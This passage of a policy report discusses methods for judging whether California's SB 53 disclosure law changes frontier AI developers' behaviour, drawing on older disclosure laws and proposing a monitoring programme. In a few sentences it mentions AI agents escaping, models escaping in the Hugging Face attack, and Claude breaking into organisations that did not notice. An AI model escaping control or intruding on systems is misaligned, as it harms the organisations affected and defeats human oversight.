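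### A synthetic comparison company

If no single company is a good match for the company covered by the law, an analyst can try to combine several uncovered companies into one. In a synthetic control study, the analyst gives each uncovered company a weight so that their weighted average follows the covered company as closely as possible before the law. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 100 per cent. The gap that opens after the law is the estimated effect. The analyst has to assume that, without the law, the weighted average would have kept matching the covered company.

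The institute's 2025 scores show how easy it is to find a match that means little. A mixture of 80 per cent Z.ai and 20 per cent DeepSeek has exactly Meta's score:

0.8 × 1.12 + 0.2 × 1.02 = 1.10

A mixture of about 86 per cent Z.ai and 14 per cent Alibaba Cloud also matches Meta's earlier score. If DeepSeek improved in 2026 and Alibaba Cloud did not, the two mixtures would give different estimates of SB 53's effect on Meta, and analysts could not tell from a single earlier score which was right. They normally reduce this problem by matching companies over many earlier periods, but few consistent scores exist from before the law.

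The leading companies have no match. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest component, so no combination of companies that score 1.12 or less can reach Anthropic's 2.67. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic's disclosures closely resemble OpenAI's, but OpenAI cannot serve as the comparison because the same laws cover both companies.

### Mandated and unmandated items in the same documents

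A more promising comparison is within a single company, between the disclosures SB 53 requires of large developers and those it leaves optional. If the law works, the required disclosures should improve more than the optional ones.

The comparison removes the influence of anything that affects all of a company's disclosures equally. A new chief executive who dislikes publicity might cut every kind of disclosure, and a larger communications team might expand every kind, but neither change would alter the gap between the two groups of items.

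Here is an invented case. A monitor scores the same companies before and after a law, and each figure is the percentage of items that the companies disclose:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated items | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Unmandated items | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Gap | 10 | 18 | +8 |

Disclosure of the items the law required rose by 20 points, while disclosure of items it did not require rose by 12. The monitor assumes that the required items would also have risen by 12 points without the law, so it estimates the law's effect as the remaining 8 points.

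This is correct only if the law had no effect on the unmandated items. In general, the method measures the difference between two effects:

estimate = effect on mandated items − effect on unmandated items

Three quite different laws could therefore produce the same estimate:

| What the law did | Effect on mandated items | Effect on unmandated items | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed only the mandated items | +8 | 0 | 8 |
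| Made companies more open in general | +11 | +3 | 8 |
| Drew effort away from unmandated items | +4 | −4 | 8 |

The second law also raises the unmandated items by 3 points, perhaps because lawyers who check the mandated parts of a document ask for clearer answers in the rest of it. The true effect on mandated items is 11 points, but the comparison subtracts the 3-point rise, so its estimate of 8 is too low.

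Under the third law, staff who used to write about energy use or training data now spend their time on the mandated risk assessments. Without the law, unmandated items would have risen by 16 points instead of 12, so the true effect on mandated items is only 4 points and the estimate is double the true effect. If there are as many mandated items as unmandated ones, the law has changed what companies disclose without making them more open overall.

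To check for diversion and spillover, a monitor can ask companies how many people work on mandated and unmandated disclosures, and compare unmandated disclosures with their earlier trend once the law begins. A fall below that trend would suggest diversion, and an unusual rise above it would suggest spillover, although public pressure could also cause a rise.

Earlier scores also help to test the assumption of parallel trends. Suppose that in the year before the law, mandated items had risen from 44 to 50 and unmandated ones from 38 to 40. The gap was already widening by 4 points a year. If it would have kept widening at that rate without the law, the law's effect is 4 points, not 8. There is good reason to expect this pattern in AI, because CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

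### Choosing the items

Several laws apply to the same documents, so another law may require an item that SB 53 leaves optional. The examples below draw mainly on METR's summary, which compares the state laws with the safety chapter of the EU Code.

| Item | SB 53 | EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the framework | Full text, with permitted redactions | A summary, and only if needed to assess or reduce risk |
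| Explaining a material change to it | Public justification within 30 days | Changelog for the AI Office |
| Assessing the risk of harmful manipulation | Not required | Required |
| Using outside evaluators for a new frontier model | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them | Required, with exceptions |
| Disclosing the water used in training | Not required | Not required |

A monitor studying California's SB 53 should not use harmful manipulation as a comparison item that the law doesn't require if the companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice. European rules could raise scores on that item and make SB 53's effect look smaller than it is. Among the items SB 53 does require, publishing the justification for a change is a better choice, because the Code requires companies to explain changes only to regulators.

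The transparency index includes some indicators that are close to what SB 53 requires, such as risk thresholds, measures against model theft and evaluations before release. It also includes indicators that are far from the law's requirements, such as water use, the company's organisation chart and its largest business customers.

Water use disclosures are unlikely to be affected by SB 53, but they are also a poor guide to how safety disclosures would have changed without the law. After the Hugging Face attack, the public wanted to know about escaped models, not water. The same alarm would affect disclosure of an optional safety item, such as the number of days that outside testers had with a model, but companies might also improve that disclosure while preparing documents for SB 53. A monitor should therefore calculate the estimate twice, once with items closely related to the law's requirements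 and once with distant ones. The result is more believable if both versions give about 8 points than if one gives 8 and the other gives zero.

There are still few companies, and items from the same company are not independent. A monitor that scores 40 items at each of five companies should therefore calculate one estimate per company. If the law had no effect and each estimate was equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would be positive about 3 per cent of the time, and four or more would be positive about 19 per cent of the time. Even this design therefore needs nearly unanimous results to suggest that the law had an effect, and it would still measure disclosure, not safety.

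### What an agency could randomise

Choosing at random which companies the law covered would solve most of these problems, but no agency can do this. SB 53, for example, does not let officials excuse half of the large developers from publishing a framework.

An agency usually has more freedom over how it does its own work. The choices California makes as it begins to implement the law include how detailed frameworks should be and how to triage information about incidents, according to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study. An agency could probably use a lottery to decide three things, provided that every company receives whatever review the law requires.

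- **Which reports get a detailed review.** The agency would check every report for completeness and randomly choose half for a closer reading.
- **The order of reviews.** Every company would get a detailed review, but some would wait a year for it.
- **The wording of feedback.** Some companies would receive a general reminder of their duties, and others a list of specific gaps in their documents.

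There are 20 ways to choose three of six companies for early review. The clearest result such a trial could produce is that all three improve more than the three that waited, which would happen by chance one time in 20, or 5 per cent of the time.

The agency could get more data from the same companies by randomising topics. SB 53 requires each framework to cover ten topics, so the agency could draw five at random for each company, send detailed comments on those and score all ten in the next version. Six companies would supply 60 topic scores. But a company criticised for its security section might rewrite the whole framework, which would make the comments seem less effective than they were.

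The agency should publish its plan before the lottery. It should keep urgent cases out of the lottery so that the experiment doesn't delay the review of a dangerous incident. The scorers should not know which topics received comments.

Such a trial would measure the effect of extra scrutiny on companies already bound by SB 53, not the effect of the law itself, because the law would apply equally to both groups. The result would still be useful. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If detailed reviews led to much better disclosures, that would support the case for regular checks. If they changed nothing, the reason might be that reviewers saw only the companies' documents and not the records behind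 them.

### Tracing a single decision

An investigator can use process tracing to reconstruct how one company made one decision, rather than compare many companies. The investigator lists the possible explanations for the decision, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it.

Evidence is valuable when it would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Bayes' rule expresses this:

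odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the law mattered ÷ probability if it did not)

An investigator might begin by thinking it equally likely that a law did or did not prompt a new safety document. The document appeared just before the law took effect. The investigator would expect that timing 90 per cent of the time if the law prompted the document and 45 per cent of the time if it did not, so the odds that it did rise to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Suppose the investigator had instead found an internal memo that set the publication date by the law's deadline, and would expect to find one 60 per cent of the time if the law prompted the document and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. The odds would then be 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. These probabilities are judgements, but writing them down lets others dispute them.

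The memo is strong evidence because it would be very unlikely to exist without the law. Similar evidence is sometimes public. Mojica-Hanke (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026) searched files and discussions on Hugging Face for explicit references to the EU's AI Act and found few. When developers mentioned the Act in their notes on file changes, they were mainly updating material that supports compliance. Those notes are good evidence that the Act prompted those particular edits. The rarity of references does not show that the Act had little effect, since a developer can respond to a law without naming it.

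Contribution analysis applies similar reasoning to a longer chain of events. The investigator sets out the steps by which a law is supposed to work, then examines the evidence and rival explanations for each step. They judge whether it is credible that the law contributed to the outcome, perhaps along with other causes, but do not estimate how much.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The release is a good case for both methods because it is well documented, and it has at least four possible explanations.

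SB 53 prompted Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic introduced the document by noting that the new law required a published framework, and called it "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Zhu found that the July 2026 version includes a promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, and that this promise follows the California statute almost word for word. Earlier versions are no longer available, so nobody outside the company can check whether the December text contained the same promise.

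**Anthropic might have published the new framework without a legal requirement.** It had published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and much of the new framework describes practices it had followed for years. That history explains the framework's content well, but not why Anthropic published a second document. Anthropic kept the older policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may differ from what regulators require. Without new legal duties, it would have had little reason to separate the two.

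European rules probably shaped part of Anthropic's framework. The company had signed the EU Code, which, like California's law, requires a framework. In March 2026 it revised the risk tiers in "all four systemic risk categories" and added tiers for harmful manipulation. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and harmful manipulation is on the Code's list of risks but not California's. European rules explain the December publication less well, because companies had been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, enforcement did not begin until August 2026, and the Code does not generally require companies to publish the full text.

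Anthropic's support for disclosure may have influenced both SB 53 and the company's own conduct. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and earlier that year had proposed a federal law that would require public frameworks. A common cause of this kind would mean that SB 53 explains less of Anthropic's general openness, but it would not explain why a separate compliance document appeared in December.

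The most plausible conclusion is that SB 53 caused Anthropic to publish this document when it did, and that the content came mostly from existing practice and partly from European rules. If Newsom had vetoed the bill, Anthropic would probably still have published its voluntary policy and sent a framework to the EU's AI Office.

Timing alone is poor evidence that a law caused a change in disclosure. Anthropic published another version of its framework on 24 July 2026, nine days before the EU could begin enforcing its rules, but according to the changelog, the main revision was due to an update of the Responsible Scaling Policy earlier that month. Several laws may also have effects at the same time. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

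Contribution analysis looks for evidence of each step between a law and its intended effect. SB 53 required a framework, and Anthropic published one. The public record has no comparable evidence that the company then tested its models differently, delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because of what the framework says. Zhu found that when Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document. An investigator could check whether the audits became more frequent or more thorough after the move.

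Internal records could also settle some of the disagreement over the framework itself. A draft from before September 2025 would weaken the claim that SB 53 led to the framework, especially if the company had written the draft for the EU's AI Office. A budget request or project plan first written after Newsom signed the law would strengthen that claim. Investigators should collect these records before interviewing staff, because people tend to remember decisions as more orderly than they were, and a company that endorsed a law has a reason to say that it worked. They could then ask each person separately what the company had planned to publish that December if Newsom vetoed the bill, and compare the answers with the dated drafts.

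## What have disclosure laws in other fields changed?

Researchers who study older disclosure laws can often compare thousands of mines, water suppliers or employers, many of which the law does not cover. A monitor of frontier AI lacks comparisons like these. Some studies found real improvements. Others found that organisations had improved a published figure without solving the underlying problem. In one of the best-known success stories, the apparent improvement disappeared when researchers collected more data.

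### Safer mines and fewer water violations

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress included a section on mine safety in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The section requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records include deaths, proposed penalties and inspectors' citations for serious safety violations. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, a US company must also file a notice within four business days. The government already published the records on a little-visited website, so the law mainly put existing information where investors would see it.

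*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to follow the new rule with about 23,500 whose owners did not. Relative to the mines not covered by the rule, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent at the covered mines, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. The injury comparison included only mines with at least five full-time workers.

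Citations might have fallen because inspectors became more lenient once citations had worse consequences for mine owners. But minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, fell too. The injury figure is also hard to manipulate, because it covers only injuries that killed a worker, disabled one permanently or kept one off work for at least a week. Public anger after the disaster is another possible cause. To test this, the researchers looked at a 2006 law that followed a similar disaster but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to it in much the same way.

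The improvement came with a fall in productivity, as coal mined per hour of work dropped by 7.1 per cent at the affected mines relative to the others. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an article from the business school where most of the researchers worked, puts the fall in productivity at 0.9 per cent, but that figure is the rise in labour costs as a share of revenue. If miners earn $25 an hour and produce four tons an hour that sell for $50 each, labour costs are 25 / (4 × 50), or 12.5 per cent of revenue, and 7.1 per cent of that is about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

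The pressure may have come from investors. Before the law, share prices did not measurably react when the government posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterwards, when the company also had to file a notice, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 per cent over five days. The evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence for the fall in injuries. Having to certify their company's financial reports may also have drawn senior managers' attention to safety.

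*Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses how far the result applies to other disclosures. An important difference between mining and frontier AI is that federal inspectors were already checking surface mines against binding rules at least twice a year, and underground mines at least four times. The 2010 law publicised the results of those inspections. SB 53, which covers frontier AI, has no inspectors and sets few safety rules.

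A second law with promising results covers drinking water. Since the late 1990s, it has required American water suppliers to give customers an annual report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with 500 or fewer customers need only provide the report on request, larger ones must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 must mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that suppliers required to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent.

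In a national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) used records from 46,900 suppliers, matching each supplier above a size threshold with a similar one below it. Annual health-related violations fell by an average of 0.023 per supplier among those that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among the matched suppliers that did not, a difference of about four violations a year for every 100 suppliers. After allowing for other differences, they estimated a reduction of around 33 per cent, which lasted at least four years. They found less robust evidence that mailing the reports made a further difference, so the duty to publish may have mattered more than the method.

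These are only the recorded violations, and the record is incomplete. According to federal auditors, states correctly reported only about 76 per cent of health-related violations to the national database. A supplier could also avoid a violation by taking more samples instead of cleaning its water. Under the bacteria rule of the time, a large supplier broke the standard if more than 5 per cent of a month's samples tested positive. Three positive samples out of 50 (6 per cent) would be a violation, but if ten more samples were clean, three out of 60 (5 per cent) would not. An earlier study had found strategic sampling in Massachusetts. Baker and colleagues could not check for it nationally because they would have needed paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers.

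Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the improvement is that suppliers learned to manage their systems better, though they had no data on internal processes to test this. Customers probably did not cause it by switching suppliers, since almost every supplier is a local monopoly. The effect also did not vary with customers' income or politics, as it might have if richer or more politically active communities had demanded cleaner water. If Baker and colleagues are right, a disclosure law can change an organisation even when few outsiders read what it publishes. A monitor of AI developers would have to look for such changes in the companies' internal records.

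### Changing the number in unintended ways

An organisation can improve a published figure in ways that lawmakers did not intend. Since 2017, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average hourly pay each year. Researchers can compare these employers with smaller ones, which are exempt. *Wage Responses to Gender Pay Gap Reporting Requirements* (Blundell, 2021) found that the duty narrowed the gap by 1.6 percentage points. This was mainly because men's pay fell relative to men's pay at smaller employers, while women's pay rose little, if at all.

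Whether that counts as success depends on the law's aim. The gap narrowed, and Blundell found that a change in who worked at these employers did not explain it. But the law did not raise women's pay. The comparison relies on employers near the threshold, so its findings may not apply to a bank with 50,000 staff.

Heart surgery is a more troubling case. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths after bypass surgery among older patients fell by 33 per cent in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationwide. A monitor tracking only that figure would have judged the policy successful.

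But a surgeon can also lower the death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 people with a 1 per cent risk of dying and ten with a 20 per cent risk. The expected death rate is 2.9 per cent. If the surgeon refuses the ten, it falls to 1 per cent, even if some of them die for lack of surgery. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for patients' risks, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that do not appear in the data.

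Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore followed all older heart-attack patients, not only those who had surgery, because a hospital can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania shifted operations towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, cite the study's conclusion that the report cards reduced social welfare. The 2003 study covered only the first few years, so it could not rule out later benefits.

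If a law required an AI company to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests for every model it released, the company might similarly keep its riskiest models for internal use. Its published results would improve while its most dangerous work continued undisclosed. A monitor would need to count all the models a company runs, just as Dranove and colleagues counted all the heart-attack patients.

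### When reported pollution falls

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires certain American facilities to report how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and soil. Reported releases fell steeply in the following years, but the inventory has no figures from before the law to compare them with. The law also applied nationwide, so there was no group of exempt states to use as a comparison.

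The inventory's coverage has also changed. According to the Mercatus Center, a research group sceptical of regulation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required 30 per cent more industries to report and more than doubled the number of chemicals covered. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) warned of reduced coverage after the EPA allowed more facilities to file a short form instead of a detailed report. Readers looking for a trend can therefore compare only the industries and chemicals that the inventory covered throughout.

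Even then, the reporting thresholds can make releases appear to fall more than they did. A facility that uses a listed chemical but doesn't make or process it generally has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,900. Its reported releases drop from 4,000 pounds to zero, although it released only 100 pounds less. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used data from Massachusetts to estimate how much such thresholds distort conclusions about environmental performance.

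The factory may just have had fewer orders, with no dishonesty involved. AI incident counts could mislead in the same way. Under SB 53, a year in which agents escaped often but hurt nobody could produce a count of zero.

Facilities also estimate their own releases, often without measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the falls in releases that companies reported with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show similar falls. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so the mismatch does not prove that companies lied. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the reported figures against Benford's law, which says that in many sets of real measurements about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. The figures for two chemicals, lead and nitric acid, did not fit this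 pattern, which may mean that some facilities had guessed or invented them.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display to customers. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 per cent. Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted grades. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61 per cent of the adoption debates they identified.

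The original evidence looked strong. In 1998, food-related hospital admissions fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also compared food-related admissions with those for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner restaurants should not affect.

Ho and colleagues had originally planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of restaurant grades in a randomised trial around Seattle, but admissions varied too much to detect even a 20 per cent fall. To learn why Los Angeles had seemed different, they extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. They also collected reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are much more common than admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 confirmed cases of salmonella a year, compared with 213 hospital admissions.

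The longer series showed a salmonella outbreak across Southern California, one of the largest in the state's history, which investigators traced mainly to eggs from a single ranch. Cases in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and had fallen by about a fifth before restaurant grading began. In 1998 they fell by another 20 per cent, but they fell by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

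Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies a method to places where the policy did not change. They used the original model on the rest of Southern California, where no county had introduced grades during the period, and found an effect as large as the one in Los Angeles.

The original model also lacked a term. It allowed food-related and other digestive admissions to follow different trends in Los Angeles but forced them to follow the same trend in the comparison area. Using Southern California as that area shows how much this can matter. The changes here are in logarithms, in which −0.19 means a fall of about 17 per cent:

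| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | What the original model assumed for the rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related admissions | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive admissions | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

The effect of grading is the difference between the two areas in food-related admissions, minus the difference in other digestive admissions:

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

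The original model, whose estimates for Los Angeles also differ slightly, gives:

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29

That is a fall of about 25 per cent, produced almost entirely by the wrong assumption about the comparison area.

With the rest of California as the comparison, as in the original study, adding the missing term reduced the estimated fall from about 27 to 18 per cent where grades were mandatory, and from about 24 to 14 per cent where they were voluntary. The effect became indistinguishable from zero only when the researchers also accounted for the outbreak. They did this either by using Southern California as the comparison, or by keeping the whole state but including infections with campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, so that salmonella had less influence on the total.

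Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have made food safer across the region.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought it unlikely that the grades caused the fall in foodborne illness. The fall had begun in 1994, four years before the grades, and was just as large elsewhere in Southern California as in Los Angeles. It also appeared in the first three months of 1998, although inspectors needed time to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. When Handan-Nader and Ho added data from just two earlier years, 1993 and 1994, Los Angeles's trend before grading no longer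 matched the state's. Jin and Leslie also conceded that results that included the missing term were more trustworthy.

The reanalysis is more convincing than the original study. It shows that there is little credible evidence that the grades affected health, though they may still have done so. Ho and colleagues did not dispute that inspection scores rose or that customers responded. But higher scores may not mean cleaner kitchens, because Jin and Leslie had themselves noticed that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the cut-off for a better grade. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), which draws on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in how grading worked in practice.

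Nobody re-examined the illness result for nearly 15 years, partly because hospital data were hard to obtain. An agency that publishes AI figures could make such errors easier to catch by also giving researchers the underlying data, under confidentiality rules if necessary.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The best-known sceptics of mandatory disclosure, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that it has failed in many fields, from loans to medical consent. Their main argument is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it accurately, and readers must notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If each of these five steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about 33 per cent of the time.

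Better drafting does not easily solve the problem. A full account of a complex risk is too long for most people to read, while a short one leaves out important information. Even a good disclosure competes for attention with all the others people receive, and many people would rather not make complicated decisions at all.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain why governments keep passing disclosure laws. Disclosure appears to cost little, it lets legislators show that they have acted, and companies prefer it to stricter rules. When it fails, legislators can require more of it. The main harm may be that legislators pass these laws instead of stronger ones. The Los Angeles result has not held up, which supports their argument because they had once treated restaurant grades as a rare example of simple disclosure that worked.

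Other reviews find mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing-home ratings had a minimal effect in steering patients to better homes, and school grades affected house prices only briefly. *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) found little evidence that disclosure policies work as intended, but concluded that disclosure often changes the behaviour of those who must disclose, for better or worse, even when it hardly affects the people who receive the information. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021) reviewed research on companies' social and environmental reports and stressed that a mandate's effects depend on how well a government enforces it.

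These reviews suggest that the sceptics' argument is strongest against disclosures meant to help ordinary people choose. Mine owners and water suppliers seem to have improved without many people reading their reports. SB 53 does not depend on ordinary chatbot users reading safety frameworks either. The frameworks' likely readers are regulators, journalists, researchers and rival companies, who have more time and expertise but may still lack the information or the power to act.

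Ben-Shahar and Schneider's political argument, that disclosure can take the place of stricter regulation, is harder to dismiss. California passed SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required independent audits, so disclosure may have replaced a stricter law there. But OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not require, helped prompt proposals for minimum safety standards. If the Legislature adopts them, information will have led to stronger rules. If it only asks companies for longer reports, that will be another example of disclosure taking the place of stricter regulation.

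### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Researchers chose to study these laws partly because they had data on them, so a handful of cases cannot prove what makes disclosure work. The cases do suggest four conditions worth checking: an outcome that everyone measures the same way, identifiable people who can act on the information, many reporting organisations, and data from a source other than those organisations.

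| Case | Outcome | Who could act | Reporting units | Independent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Citations and serious injuries | Investors, managers | About 2,700 mines | Federal inspections |
| Drinking water | Violations of health standards | Suppliers' managers, customers | 46,900 suppliers | Limited; suppliers take their own samples |
| British pay gaps | Hourly pay | Workers, managers | About 10,000 employers | Payroll survey |
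| Heart surgery | Deaths after surgery | Patients, doctors | Hospitals in two states | Medicare records |
| Toxic releases | Pounds released | Residents, investors | Thousands of facilities | Air monitors for some chemicals |
| Restaurant grades | Food-related illness | Diners | Over 20,000 restaurants in one county | Hospital and laboratory records |
| Frontier AI under SB 53 | No standard measure | Regulators, business customers, rivals | A handful of companies | Very little |

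The four conditions do not guarantee success. Heart surgery met them all, but surgeons could improve their figures by choosing their patients. A further condition is that an organisation cannot easily improve its figure without improving what the figure measures. Los Angeles had thousands of restaurants, but it counted as a single county in the illness study, and an outbreak had hit it at the wrong time for the study. Many reporting units and independent data mainly help researchers detect an effect, so a law could change a few AI companies profoundly without there being enough data to prove it.

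Frontier AI has no outcome measure comparable to serious injuries per hour worked. Companies design their own frameworks and decide which capability tests to run, so their results are hard to combine. The nearest equivalent would be incidents per agent hour, but SB 53 does not require companies to report agent hours.

Safety information about frontier AI does have identifiable users. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and legislators held a hearing. A hospital or bank buying AI services could ask about incidents before signing a contract. But customers can't use California's anonymised totals to choose between companies. In mining, by contrast, investors learned within days which company had received a danger order.

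The small number of frontier model developers is the hardest limitation to remove. The mine study covered 151 companies, and even the British employers near the pay-gap reporting threshold far outnumber these developers. Counting each model or test separately would not help much, because results from the same company are not independent.

Independent data are scarce but easier to improve. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed before Anthropic told them, so victims' reports cannot yet provide the independent check that air monitors provide for pollution. The Illinois audits will provide some outside evidence from 2028. California's proposal for independent testing against minimum standards would be closer to the pre-2010 system for mines, in which inspectors checked every site against the same rules. The mine study suggests that publishing such results prominently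 could reduce harm further, even if they were already available elsewhere.

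## How could a five-year monitoring programme be built?

An agency such as California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's new office could ask every large frontier developer the same questions each quarter and publish the results each year. After four years, independent evaluators could judge what had changed and why. No agency has done this for frontier AI, but Australia's online safety regulator has run a similar programme with some of the world's largest technology companies.

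### The Australian precedent

On 22 July 2024 the eSafety Commissioner sent legally enforceable notices to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp. As eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains, each company must report every six months for two years on how it tackles child sexual abuse on its services, including grooming and sexual extortion (threats to share someone's intimate images).

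eSafety's *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) covers the second half of 2024 and serves as the baseline. No company used tools to detect live-streamed abuse on every part of its service. Moderators at Threads, which Meta owns, took a median of 33 minutes to respond to users' reports of abuse, while WhatsApp's took about 27 hours.

Later reports recorded both improvements and setbacks. According to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*, in the first half of 2025 Snap cut its median time for dealing with a report from 90 minutes to 11, but Discord abandoned a trial of software that looks for extortion in messages. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* found that Microsoft had since built a tool to detect live abuse in Teams video calls. No other company in the series was using such tools in video calls.

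eSafety concludes that regular reporting "is improving transparency and accountability". The first part of that claim is sound, because the public can now compare named companies on the same questions. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, went further in February 2026, when she said that the reports were achieving their aim of making services safer, according to eSafety. The reports do show that some companies adopted better tools after the notices began. They don't show that the notices were the reason, because eSafety did not compare these companies with others that received no periodic notice. It had also chosen the eight partly because many had given worrying answers to earlier one-off notices, so they had plenty of room to improve. Mandatory industry codes covered some of the same abuse, and eSafety did not test every answer.

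The Australian regulator can also penalise companies that don't answer. After X Corp. left some questions in a one-off notice blank, eSafety issued a penalty notice for A$610,500 in 2023, which the company challenged in court instead of paying. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to set questions, so its form would have to be voluntary at first. New York's office could consider making its form compulsory through its rule-making power. Either office could publish the names of companies that declined to take part.

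### Year by year

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluating policy, separates monitoring from evaluation. Monitoring is used to track whether a government did what it planned and how its measures of success are changing. Evaluation is used to judge whether the policy worked, for whom and why. The *Magenta Book* advises planning both before a policy starts, because an agency may need baseline data that it cannot collect later.

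If an agency began in 2027, its programme could look like this:

| Year | Work | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (2027) | Archive all frameworks, transparency reports and changelogs; test the form with companies; choose and freeze the core indicators; score the archived documents | Codebook, analysis plan, baseline scores, list of missing documents |
| One (2028) | Collect the form every quarter; score new documents; compare answers with the first Illinois audits | First annual results, with no claims about trends in the form's data |
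| Two (2029) | Repeat with the same questions | Annual results, with changes for the constant panel |
| Three (2030) | Repeat; ask outsiders to review the programme; score any replacement indicator alongside the old one | Annual results and interim review |
| Four (2031) | Repeat; appoint independent evaluators and agree their access to confidential records | Annual results |
| Five (2032) | Evaluators examine the whole period and trace selected company decisions; routine collection continues | Independent evaluation, the agency's reply, and data that others can reuse |

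The interim review should examine the programme more than the companies. Reviewers would check how many companies answer, how often coders agree, and whether any indicator no longer distinguishes between companies. They should also be free to recommend ending the programme. For example, if only two companies still answer in 2030, continuing for two more years may not be worth the money.

Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink (2026), in *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, an annex to the Magenta Book, advise evaluators to finish, date and archive their analysis plans before they collect data. Committing to a method in advance protects the results from wishful thinking and makes it easier for an agency to resist pressure to change the method when the results are unflattering. The plan should separate predictions the agency intends to test from patterns it hopes to explore. It should also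 contain "what if" rules, such as how to treat two companies that merge. If the agency has to depart from the plan, it should explain why and still publish the result that follows the plan most closely.

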